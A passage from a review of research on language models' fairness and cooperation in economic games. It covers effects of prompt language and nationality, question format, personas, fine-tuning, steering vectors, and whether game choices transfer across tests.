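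Differences are harder to find in the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. Most countries had too few experiments for a separate test, so they grouped the countries into eight regions. Features of the experiments, such as the size of the sum, explained 14% of the variation in average offers. Adding the regions raised this to 21%, but no region differed significantly from the eastern United States.

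Region mattered more for responders. Including it raised the share of variation in rejection rates that was explained from 34% to 48%. After adjusting for offer size and other features, the rejection rate was 13 percentage points higher in Asia than in the eastern United States, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The rate in the western United States was 7 points lower than in the eastern United States.

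Region is a poor proxy for culture. The Asian group combined Japan, Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, and average rejection rates ranged from 5% in Mongolia to 34% in Papua New Guinea. Even two countries can be hard to compare. One team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Each team sampled only one place per country, so differences between cities could explain the contradiction.

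Oosterbeek and colleagues also tested two scores devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, for individualism and for acceptance of unequal power. Neither predicted offers or rejections. A separate measure of respect for authority did predict lower offers. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's individualism did predict behavior in a set of tasks that included the dictator game, so the question remains open. The question matters here because many studies of culture in language models use Hofstede's scores, and a model could match a country's scores but bargain very differently from its people.

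### Language, stated nationality and country of origin

Researchers can bring culture into an experiment by changing the language of the prompt, stating a nationality, or comparing models built in different countries, and each method tests something different.

Changing the language of the prompt may lead a model to draw on different training text, but it may also make the rules harder to understand. A model with poor Gujarati could reject an offer because it misread the terms. Stating a nationality in an English prompt avoids this problem but invites stereotypes. The effect may also depend on whether the nationality belongs to the model's assigned role or to the user. The prompt "Answer as a person from Japan" instructs the model to imitate someone, whereas a model told "I am from Japan" may adjust its answers to please the user.

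Nobody can change where an existing model was built, so a test of national origin has to compare different models. These models also differ in size, age and training.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, show that models answer differently when they imitate a native speaker in English than when they use the speaker's language. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about personal conflicts. Each model either read and answered the question in one of 12 languages or answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language. When the models had to choose between confrontation, withdrawal and a less direct approach, they chose confrontation more often as imitated speakers. This experiment concerned advice, but researchers studying bargaining could easily confuse the effect of a language with the effect of imitating its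 speakers.

### Bargaining in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how language affects play in an ultimatum game over 100 units. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since superseded. In each language, every model played every other model 30 times in each role, for a total of 360 games.

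The rules were always in English. For the three Indian languages, the system prompt added "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The models wrote 92% to 97% of their turns in the right language.

| Language | Acceptance rate | Average first offer | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
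| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 63.3 | 33.4 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |

Sinha and colleagues compared every pair of languages, then corrected for the false positives that many tests produce. After the correction, acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but not in Hindi. First offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in every other language. The only significant difference in either player's payoff was that proposers earned more in Punjabi than in Gujarati.

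Lower offers could explain some of the extra refusals in Punjabi, but not those in Gujarati, where the average first offer was almost the same as in English. The responders may have been more demanding in Gujarati or understood the negotiation less well.

A refusal in this experiment also may not always have ended the game, whereas in the standard game it leaves both players with nothing. In English, the two payoffs add up to about 98 units, although the responder accepted only 93% of the time. If every refusal had left both players with nothing, the total could not have exceeded 93. Some refusals probably led to a counteroffer that the other player accepted, so the acceptance rates are not directly comparable with those from one-shot games.

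The English games had no instruction about language, so any difference between English and an Indian language could come from the instruction, which might suggest an ethnic identity or a tougher style as well as a language. Comparisons among the Indian languages avoid this problem because the instructions differed only in the language's name. The 7-unit gap between Hindi and Punjabi offers is therefore better evidence of an effect of language than any comparison with English.

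Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings of the instruction and a version in the target language. Each cell below gives the acceptance rate and the average first offer.

| Language | First rewording | Second rewording | Instruction in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3%, 41.4 | 93.3%, 43.0 | 91.9%, 42.8 |
| Hindi | 87.5%, 42.7 | 89.2%, 46.4 | 83.7%, 46.0 |
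| Punjabi | 70.0%, 37.4 | 75.8%, 39.1 | 68.9%, 41.1 |
| Gujarati | 78.3%, 41.7 | 73.3%, 41.6 | 75.3%, 44.6 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English every time, but the gap varied. For Punjabi, it was 6 percentage points with the original instruction and 23 with the instruction in Punjabi. Punjabi also had the lowest average offer under every wording, but its difference from English was significant in only one of the three repetitions, and its difference from Hindi was significant in two.

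The other results were less robust. With the original wording, negotiations were about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages than in English. This difference disappeared with the first rewording, and negotiations were shorter than in English when the instructions were in the target language. Payoffs also changed with the first rewording. Punjabi proposers earned 75 units and responders 22, compared with 64 and 35 in English, and both differences were significant. Only the lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi fully replicated, although Sinha and colleagues say that the main pattern "replicates consistently".

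The effect of language also varied by game. In a buyer-seller game, language made no significant difference to who got the better price. In a resource-exchange game, players traded more in the Indian languages, but their payoffs hardly changed.

The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether Punjabi speakers would make lower offers than Hindi speakers. Sinha and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real communities.

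### Stating a nationality

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) separated language from stated nationality more carefully. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a conflict with a manager. The prompts were in English or in the main language of one of the countries studied, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each answer from 1 for collectivist to 5 for individualist.

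Naming the country in the prompt affected the advice more than changing the language did. Compared with a baseline of English prompts that named no country, naming it made the advice more collectivist by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, depending on the model, while using the local language instead made it more collectivist by 0.32 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because each model gave only ten baseline answers.

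When the country was already stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. Both shifts are small, and neither would clearly remain significant after correcting for testing three models. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

The audit scores advice rather than choices in a game. A model that tells a user to respect her parents' wishes gives up nothing itself and is not dividing anything. The results still suggest that a bargaining experiment should vary language and nationality separately, since the effect of a language may depend on the model.

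A stated nationality can also move a model towards an outdated stereotype. Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, but the models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than that score would predict. The exact size of this gap means little, because advice ratings and rescaled survey averages measure different things.

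Other results on stated nationality are mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey based on Hofstede's work and told them to answer as people from six countries. Seven models moved closer to the countries' real scores overall. But when told to answer as French people, the models moved further from France on average and ended up closer to the United States.

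### Where the model was built

A Chinese model might have learned Chinese norms from its training data or from the people who rated its answers. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found support for this idea in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debate website. The two groups differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do on all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Switching between English and Chinese did not change the models' values much. However, the comparison between the two groups used only statements on which they disagreed, which exaggerates the difference.

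Luther and Brown reached the opposite conclusion. When no nationality was stated, five of their eight models scored closest to the United States, including DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. The two DeepSeek models' scores differed from China's by more than 40 points per dimension on average, but from the United States' by less than 17. The conclusions may differ because the DeepSeek versions or the questions were different.

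The ultimatum offers reported earlier also suggest that a model's national origin only weakly predicts its offers. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, American models made both the lowest and the highest average offers, and the DeepSeek model's average offer was well between them.

### Profiles that depend on the question format

Wording can change a model's offers, as the previous section showed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that a model's apparent cultural profile may also come from the format of the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number.

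Both changes shifted the models' answers without affecting the meaning of the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. In principle, just reversing a list could make a model seem to come from a different country.

Khan and colleagues also found that a model resembling a country on some values did not reliably resemble it on others. Prompts that told a model to adopt a culture's perspective gave erratic results, even after the researchers optimised them.

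They also reexamined an experiment in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. The main findings did not replicate when models could say they were indifferent. In the ultimatum game, a responder must likewise accept or reject, so a model with no real preference still has to choose, and a slight bias towards one word could look like a cultural norm.

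Khan and colleagues compare how much format changes models' answers with how much people's answers differ between countries. But people's survey answers can also depend on format, so a fairer comparison would make the same changes to the questions for both models and people. A bargaining experiment can also ask a proposer to name an amount instead of choosing from a list of options.

Format distorts comparisons between nationalities when it affects some more than others, but not when it raises every nationality's offer by 5 points. Sinha and colleagues found an uneven effect across languages, with changes to the instruction lowering acceptance by up to 18 points in Punjabi but never by more than 5 in Hindi. Format effects are therefore a serious problem for bargaining games too, but researchers can measure them by using several wordings.

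### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test would compare a model's choices with those of people who played the same game, for similar stakes, in each society. The human data should come from several places in each country, given the conflicting results for the United States and Japan. Ideally, the data should also be unpublished when the developer trains the model. Otherwise, a model playing the role of a Lamelara whale hunter might offer 58% only because its training data described the experiment.

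The researchers would also need to try several wordings of the game, to check that the differences between societies persist when the wording changes. They should study responders as closely as proposers, because region explained more of the variation in rejections than in offers.

Finally, the model should put the societies in the right order. Average closeness to the human data is a poor substitute. The Machiguenga, Tsimané, Orma, Aché and Lamelara offered an average of 26%, 37%, 44%, 51% and 58% respectively. A model that offered 42% for all five would miss by only about 10 points on average, despite showing no differences between them. A model whose offers were always 15 points too high would miss by more but would get every difference right.

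*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' value profiles for different countries were very close together, near the middle of most scales. A model with such profiles can seem fairly accurate for many countries without distinguishing between them.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If *d* is the difference between a society's rank in the human data and its rank in the model's answers, and *n* is the number of societies, then

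ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the orders are identical. If a model swapped the Tsimané and the Orma but ranked the other three correctly, ρ would be 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A correct order is less likely to be luck when there are more societies, because a random order would be right one time in six for three societies but only one time in 120 for five. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between societies, so researchers should also check whether the model's offers vary as much between them as people's do.

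None of the model experiments described above meets all these conditions. Sinha and colleagues used a bargaining game and four versions of the instruction but had no human players. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, compared a model with people, though not in a bargaining game. They had GPT-3.5, now long superseded, imitate 7,286 people from 15 countries who had rated how much a news article persuaded them or moved them to act. Stating a person's country made the imitation more accurate, but using the person's native language made it less accurate. The same design would work for the ultimatum game, with each person's offer or minimum acceptable share in place of the ratings.

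## Changing a model's preferences with personas, training and steering

Besides giving a model a nationality in the prompt, a researcher can tell it to be selfish, train it on selfish choices, or alter its internal activations while it decides. If each of these changes the model's offers, it is less clear what its original offers measured.

The original offers may reflect a disposition, a tendency that training built into the model and that persists across prompts. They may reflect a role, since a model with no instructions about its character may still answer as the helpful assistant it usually plays. Or they may reflect how the model interprets the task. For example, it may guess that the user wants the fair answer rather than the profitable one. A model can have a disposition even if its offers can be deliberately changed, just as a generous person can follow an instruction to play a miser.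 It is more informative to see which other choices change along with the offers and which stay the same.

### Personas that care about one thing

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026, first drafted in 2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning gave models personas in six dictator games from Charness and Rabin's experiments. In these games, the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions instead of naming an amount. Because the total can differ between the two, the games can separate a preference for equality from a preference for efficiency, meaning the largest combined payoff.

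Two choices can distinguish dictators who care only about equality, only about their own money, or only about efficiency. In the first, the dictator can choose 400 for each player, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. Only the dictator who cares about efficiency gives the other player 750. In the second, she can choose 700 for herself and 200 for the other, or 600 for each. Only the selfish dictator takes the 700.

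Each persona was a single sentence, such as "You only care about fairness between players". Horton and colleagues ran every persona 100 times per game on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, all of which newer models have since replaced. The four models nearly always chose the option their persona implied. The few exceptions included DeepSeek and Llama 3, which did not follow the fairness persona when the equal option left both players worse off.

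Without a persona, Llama 3 tended to be selfish, while the other three models favored the larger total. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o always gave exactly half in the ordinary dictator game, but the total in that game is fixed, so it can't show whether a model prefers a larger one. A dictator who takes 375 so that the other player can have 750, when both could have had 400, gives up 25 to end up with less than the other player, which no positive envy parameter (α) can explain.

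The order of the options might explain some of GPT-4o's apparent preference for efficiency, however. With the efficiency persona, GPT-4o chose the second option in five of the six games, so a bias towards the second option would produce much the same choices. Many of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested favored one position in a list.

Personas also change models' fairness judgments. In a 1986 survey, about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 about this scenario, using six political personas and four price increases. Socialist personas produced harsher judgments than libertarian ones, and all 100 answers were identical in about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price. People who share a political label disagree more than that, so the personas probably produced stereotypes.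 In a version translated into ten languages, liberal personas produced more tolerant judgments of price increases than moderate ones, perhaps because "liberal" means something different outside the English-speaking world.

A model that follows one-sentence personas this closely can play these roles, but that doesn't show that its default behavior is also a role. It may be more revealing that two models told to care only about fairness still refused to make both players worse off. This could reflect a disposition that the persona did not override, or a sensible reading of the word "fairness".

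### Tuning personas to match people

Real people are not purely selfish or purely fair, so Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of personas that came closest to human choices. Let *E*, *F* and *S* be the shares of efficiency, fairness and self-interest agents that choose the first option in a game, and let *H* be the share of people who do. The weights *w* minimise

Σ (*w*ₑ*E* + *w*ᶠ*F* + *w*ₛ*S* − *H*)²

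over the six games, where no weight is negative and the three add up to 1. For GPT-4o the result was 37% efficiency, 10% fairness and 53% self-interest. For the other three models the fairness persona received no weight at all. This is weak evidence about people's taste for equality, because the persona was so extreme. It called for the equal option even in the game where that option hurt both players, and no human participant chose it there.

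A mixture that fits six games may still fail in a seventh. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of an agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. It could match human offers perfectly in a $20 dictator game, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. They therefore tuned personas on one set of games and tested them on others.

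Manning and Horton gave each agent a persona with scores from 1 to 10 for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. They used a computer search to try 20 sets of three such agents, all run on GPT-4o, and kept the set that best matched people in the six dictator games. For comparison, they ran the same search with irrelevant traits: fondness for the television comedy *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim.

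The first test used 20 two-stage games, also by Charness and Rabin. The first player either takes a given division or lets the second player choose between two others. Some of these games come close to the ultimatum game. In one, the second player chooses whether she gets 200 and the first player 800, or both get nothing. A responder in the ultimatum game faces the same choice after an offer of 20%.

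The second test used eight new three-player games and 494 human participants. Manning and Horton registered the design and the tuned personas before collecting the human data. The table gives the average gap between the share of agents and the share of people who chose an option, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column, calculated from the published human choices, gives the gap for a forecaster who always predicts 50%.

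| Games | No persona | Tuned personas | Irrelevant traits | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for tuning | 0.42 | 0.20 | no better than no persona | 0.23 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | about the same as no persona | 0.21 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | slightly better than no persona | 0.27 |
| New three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.264 | not calculated |

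The tuned personas always did better than GPT-4o without a persona, and the irrelevant traits hardly helped, so the content of the persona matters. The improvement looks less impressive beside the last column. GPT-4o on its own gives nearly the same answer every time, so its errors are large wherever people disagree, and any mixture of agents would reduce them. The tuned personas were only slightly better than predicting 50% for the first player, but much better for the second, whose decision most resembles a responder's.

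In seven of the eight three-player games, people split fairly evenly between the two options, and in the eighth they all chose the same one. If the splits in those seven games were within about 16 percentage points of 50% on average, predicting 50% would have been more accurate than the tuned personas.

Manning and Horton tested the same method in a much larger study of strategic reasoning, where fairness was not the main issue. They drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. On average, their tuned agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without a persona.

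### Does human feedback make models generous?

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that some models offer more than half of the sum because they were trained on human feedback. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself when asked about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers. They offer a similar explanation, that this "may reflect" training to be helpful and harmless.

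Both explanations are conjectures, but they are plausible because raters who prefer considerate answers could push a model towards considerate offers. Still, feedback doesn't reliably make models generous. Developers usually train commercial chatbots on some form of feedback, yet these chatbots vary widely in generosity. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, and Llama 3 was selfish by default in Horton and colleagues' games.

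A researcher could test the effect of this training directly by having one model play the same games before and after it. Before the training, a model only continues text and may not answer a question, so the researcher could give it unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Ms. Huang decides to" from Aher and colleagues. The dictator game would be best for this test, because fear of rejection should not affect the offers.

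### Fine-tuning towards a utility function

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. Lu and colleagues used it to give two copies of GPT-4o different preferences. They calculated the best choices in economic games for a player who cares only about her own payoff, and for one who also asks what would happen if everybody acted as she does. They then trained one copy on each player's choices and the reasoning behind them.

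Both copies played the ultimatum game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma more consistently than the original and followed their intended preferences more closely. This is unsurprising because the training examples came from games of this kind. A pricing game between two competing firms was a better test. It has a competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, and a higher monopoly price, at which the firms together earn the most.

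| Prompt | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicitly encourages collusion | Near the monopoly price | Moderately above the competitive price | Slightly lower, but still above the competitive price |
| Stresses competition | Somewhat above the competitive price | At the competitive price | Well below the competitive price |

The prompt affected the original GPT-4o most and the moral copy least. Fine-tuning had therefore produced tendencies that depended less on the prompt, as one would expect of a disposition. By the same standard, GPT-4o's default behavior in this game was a weaker disposition and depended more on how it interpreted the prompt.

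The moral copy may not have learned the intended preference, though. If both firms always charged the same price, they would earn the most at the monopoly price. A player who asks what would happen if everybody did the same, and who counts only the two firms, should therefore charge more than the competitive price. The moral copy charged less when the prompt stressed competition, so it may have learned a broader idea of decent behavior that includes the customers. A model can match a utility function in its training games but depart from it in other situations.

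Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen numerical levels of risk aversion, and its choices between portfolios closely matched both targets. The same procedure could in principle train a model towards chosen values of α and β. Success would show that a developer can instil such a preference, but not where a model's existing preference came from.

### How a steering vector works

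Steering leaves both the prompt and the trained model unchanged. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researcher adds to the activations at one layer. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, built one for responders in the ultimatum game, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

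1. They ran the unaltered model on a range of offers and recorded whether it accepted each one.
2. They saved the activations *h* at the last token of each prompt.
3. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict acceptance from the activations. It computes the score *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, and a higher score means that acceptance is more likely.
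4. They divided *w* by its length to get a direction *ŵ*, and replaced *h* with *h* + λ*ŵ* while the model was answering. Here λ is the strength of the steering, not the noise parameter of the logit rule.

Adding λ*ŵ* changes the probe's score by λ times the length of *w*, so a negative λ lowers it. The probe worked best at layer 48 of 80. Fan, Murugan and colleagues then searched for the λ that moved the model's acceptance threshold to a chosen target.

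They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of 65,536 features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model had labelled each feature. They boosted the one labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions" and converted the result back into ordinary activations. Unlike a probe, which needs examples of the behavior, an autoencoder can reveal features that nobody thought to look for.

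### Steering a responder

The responder in this experiment received offers of 10 to 90 tokens out of 100, with 40 runs at each offer. Fan, Murugan and colleagues tried steering, an altruistic persona, and a prompt with six worked examples in which other responders reasoned about an offer and then accepted or rejected it. The last column gives the envy parameter (α) that each threshold implies.

| Condition | Lowest offer the model usually accepted | Implied α |
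|---|---|---|
| No change | about 30 | 0.75 |
| Altruistic persona | 10, the lowest offer tested | at most 0.13 |
| Six examples, all accepting | about 10 | 0.13 |
| Six examples, all rejecting | about 40 | 2 |
| Steering with the probe | 30 to 60, depending on strength | 0.75 and up, with no value from 50 |

The unaltered model's threshold of about 30 is surprising because the same model, the "larger Llama" in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, gave an average minimum acceptable share of only 10% there. The prompts differed, but the gap suggests that a model's stated minimum is a poor guide to the offers it will refuse. Fan, Murugan and colleagues also named the ultimatum game in their prompt, so the model may have been recalling the usual human threshold, which is also about 30.

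Steering gave finer control than a persona in a separate test with gambles. The model could take 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. Without a persona or steering, it began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. A "barely" risk-taking persona didn't change this threshold, and a "slightly" risk-taking one lowered it to between 20 and 25 tokens. Boosting two risk-related features lowered it to between 65 and 75, depending on the strength of the boost.

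In the ultimatum game, worked examples did almost as well as steering. As the share of accepting examples rose from none to all, the model's acceptance threshold fell step by step from 40 to 10. Examples may convey a preference better than a description does. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an experiment on gambles, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 either 13 of a person's past choices or the person's own written instructions. The model predicted 74% of new choices from the past choices and 71% from the instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as all 13 choices, so people's own instructions did worse because of how they were written.

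It is less clear what the probe's direction represents. Fan, Murugan and colleagues labelled every acceptance "high altruism" and every rejection "low altruism", but a selfish responder also accepts low offers. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting an offer of 10% implies only a lack of envy, and a persona that cared about fairness might well refuse the same offer.

The labels also track the size of the offer, since the model accepted mostly high offers and rejected mostly low ones. A probe could therefore predict the model's choice just by detecting offer size, and steering might change how the model represents the offer rather than how much it values the other player's payoff. One reported result also conflicts with the label. A higher score is supposed to mean more acceptance, but the average score rose as steering pushed the threshold up.

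Adding the same direction in a dictator game would help to show what it represents. If it represents altruism, the model should give more away. There is no reason to expect larger gifts if it represents the size of an offer or a tendency to say "accept", since a dictator receives no offer.

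## Whether game choices predict behaviour in other tests

A measured offer share is of limited use if it predicts only the next offer in the same game. External validity is how well a laboratory measurement predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Economists already disagreed about it when only people played these games.

### The dispute about people

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that the games can make people look kinder than they are. They modelled the utility of an action as *U* = *M* + *W*, where *M* is its moral cost or benefit and *W* is the value of the money. *M* depends on the stakes, the social norms that apply and how closely others are watching. Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher will see their decisions, so *M* may count for more there than in a shop.

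List studied sports card dealers. In an experiment, they supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, but in the real market, dealers with little reputation to protect gave little extra quality for a higher price.

In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had people play several standard games and then observed how they responded to everyday requests for help and donations. Choices in the games poorly explained both those responses and the good deeds that participants reported from their past. In a review of earlier comparisons, fewer than half of the reported links between games and field behavior were statistically significant.

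Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that most of the features they criticised also occur outside laboratories, and that experimenters can change them. He also argued that few studies directly compare laboratory and field behaviour, but that the two usually agree in those that do.

A weak correlation may also be due to noise. If reliability is the correlation between a measurement and a repetition of it, then

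*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Whether somebody gives to one charity on one afternoon depends on her mood and how much change she is carrying, so a single donation is a noisy measure of her generosity. If a game has a reliability of 0.6 and the donation has a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would be observed as only 0.17. Researchers can remove most of this noise with a language model, because they can repeat both measurements hundreds of times. If the model's choices in one test still don't predict its choices in another, noise is unlikely to be the reason.

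### Fifteen short tests and three dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes such a comparison with three freely downloadable models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took fifteen short tests totalling 220 one-shot choices. In six of the tests, which contain 165 of the choices, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, as in a dictator game. The other nine involve environmental choices, such as whether to keep tokens or spend them on retiring emission permits.

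The models also played three social dilemmas, in which each player had 10 tokens per round and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- **Public goods game:** players contribute to a shared good. If a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, contributing it costs 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** if the joint contribution falls short of a threshold, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept.
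- **Common-pool dilemma:** players draw on a shared resource that yields less the more they take, and that can collapse.

Each episode lasted one to five rounds. The partner was a script that followed a fixed rule, such as copying the model's previous move, and the prompt included the rule. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times each, for up to 1,400 episodes per model under each set of instructions.

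They then fitted one utility function to both kinds of test. Let *X* be the model's own tokens, *Y* the partner's and *E* the environmental outcome. Apart from a scaling factor,

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *a**Y*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *e**E*

where *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the partner's share of the weight on money. A negative *q* means a taste for inequality. Doubling every weight and the noise in the choices would leave all predictions unchanged, so the sizes of *m*, *q* and *e* must add up to 1.

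Without the environmental term, this function is a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula with a guilt parameter (β) of *q*/*m* + *a* and an envy parameter (α) of *q*/*m* − *a*. Because guilt exceeds envy by 2*a* and *a* cannot be negative, the function cannot describe a player with more envy than guilt, which is the usual case in Fehr and Schmidt's account of people. This limits its use for modelling responders in the ultimatum game.

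### Separating preferences from mistakes

A player may contribute little because she cares little about her partner, or because she hasn't thought beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by estimating them together with the weights. Their model includes the logit rule and a discount on future rounds. It gives the probability of an action as

*P* = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*p*(full) + ω*p*(one)] + ε/11

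Here *p*(full) is the logit probability for a player who plans ahead to the last round, and *p*(one) is the probability for a player who considers only the current round. The player considers only the current round with probability ω, and picks one of the eleven numbers at random with probability ε. Another parameter raises or lowers *p*(full) and *p*(one) for the action she took last time.

Cook and colleagues could not separate guilt, envy and noise with a dictator game over a fixed sum. The dilemmas used by Abels and colleagues vary the cost of helping, the starting gap and the returns to each player, so the choices contain more information, but they do not claim that their estimates uniquely separate preferences from mistakes.

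With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an *a* of about one half in the short tests and close to zero in every dilemma. In the public goods example, contributing is worthwhile if 0.8*a* is greater than 0.4(1 − *a*), which is true when *a* is above one third. A player with the preferences from the short tests would therefore contribute all 10 tokens if nothing else mattered to her, and one with the preferences from the dilemmas would contribute none.

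The weight on equality was near zero in both the short tests and the dilemmas, whereas Cook and colleagues estimated strong inequity aversion for other models. The weight on the environment was high in the short tests but lower in the dilemmas, where it was often close to zero.

Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the short tests to predict choices in the last round of each dilemma, when there is nothing left to plan for. The models earned more than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game, which shows that they acted more selfishly than predicted. It doesn't show how little weight they gave the partner's payoff, because the test compared payoffs and did not estimate new weights from the last rounds.

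A model that puts little weight on its partner's payoff can still leave the partner well off. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk dilemma is 10 and the partner contributes 5. If falling short carries a 90% risk of losing everything the players kept, even a selfish player gains by contributing 5. The public goods game distinguishes selfishness from concern for the partner more clearly. In that game, Muse and Qwen took high payoffs and left the partner with low ones.

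The wording probably didn't cause the selfishness, since the prompts described the choices as contributions to a community or effort on a community resource. The partner may be a better explanation. A model told that its partner follows a fixed rule may treat the partner as a program, and four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered less to an AI than to a human. The partner in a dilemma also receives her own 10 tokens each round, while the recipient in a dictator game depends on the dictator. Abels and colleagues wrote only one description of each game, so they couldn't test either explanation.

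### Predicting one dilemma from another

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, 23 of which had definite target weights. The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates.

| What the persona valued | Weight | Target | Dilemmas | Short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, not the partner's | *a* | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The partner's payoff, not its own | *a* | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
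| Equality alone | *q* | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Inequality, along with something else | *q* | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money alone | *m* | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Anything but the environment | *e* | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The models followed extreme instructions closely and moderate ones less well. In the dilemmas, personas that should have given money a weight of 0.33 gave it 0.47 on average, and those that should have given it 0.50 averaged 0.48. Results also varied between games. A persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool one.

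Abels and colleagues fitted each persona's parameters in one dilemma and applied them unchanged to another. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as a perfect planner with the persona's intended weights. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma worked best, perhaps because it combines a personal cost of contributing with a shared loss to avoid.

The transferred parameters also gave better probabilities for the observed choices than the perfect planner did, but the perfect planner is a weak baseline here. It almost never errs, so it gives nearly zero probability to any choice it would not have made. Part of the advantage must therefore come from carrying over information about mistakes.

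The results with personas also complicate the claim that short tests fail to predict strategic behavior. Estimates of *q* from the short tests closely tracked those from the dilemmas, as did estimates of *a* for Gemma and Qwen. The short tests did worse mainly for money and the environment. An instruction to care about others seems to have given these models a similar goal in both settings. Without one, they valued their partner in the short tests but hardly at all in the dilemmas. A researcher who validates a fairness test with personas could therefore overestimate how well it works on the model's default behavior.

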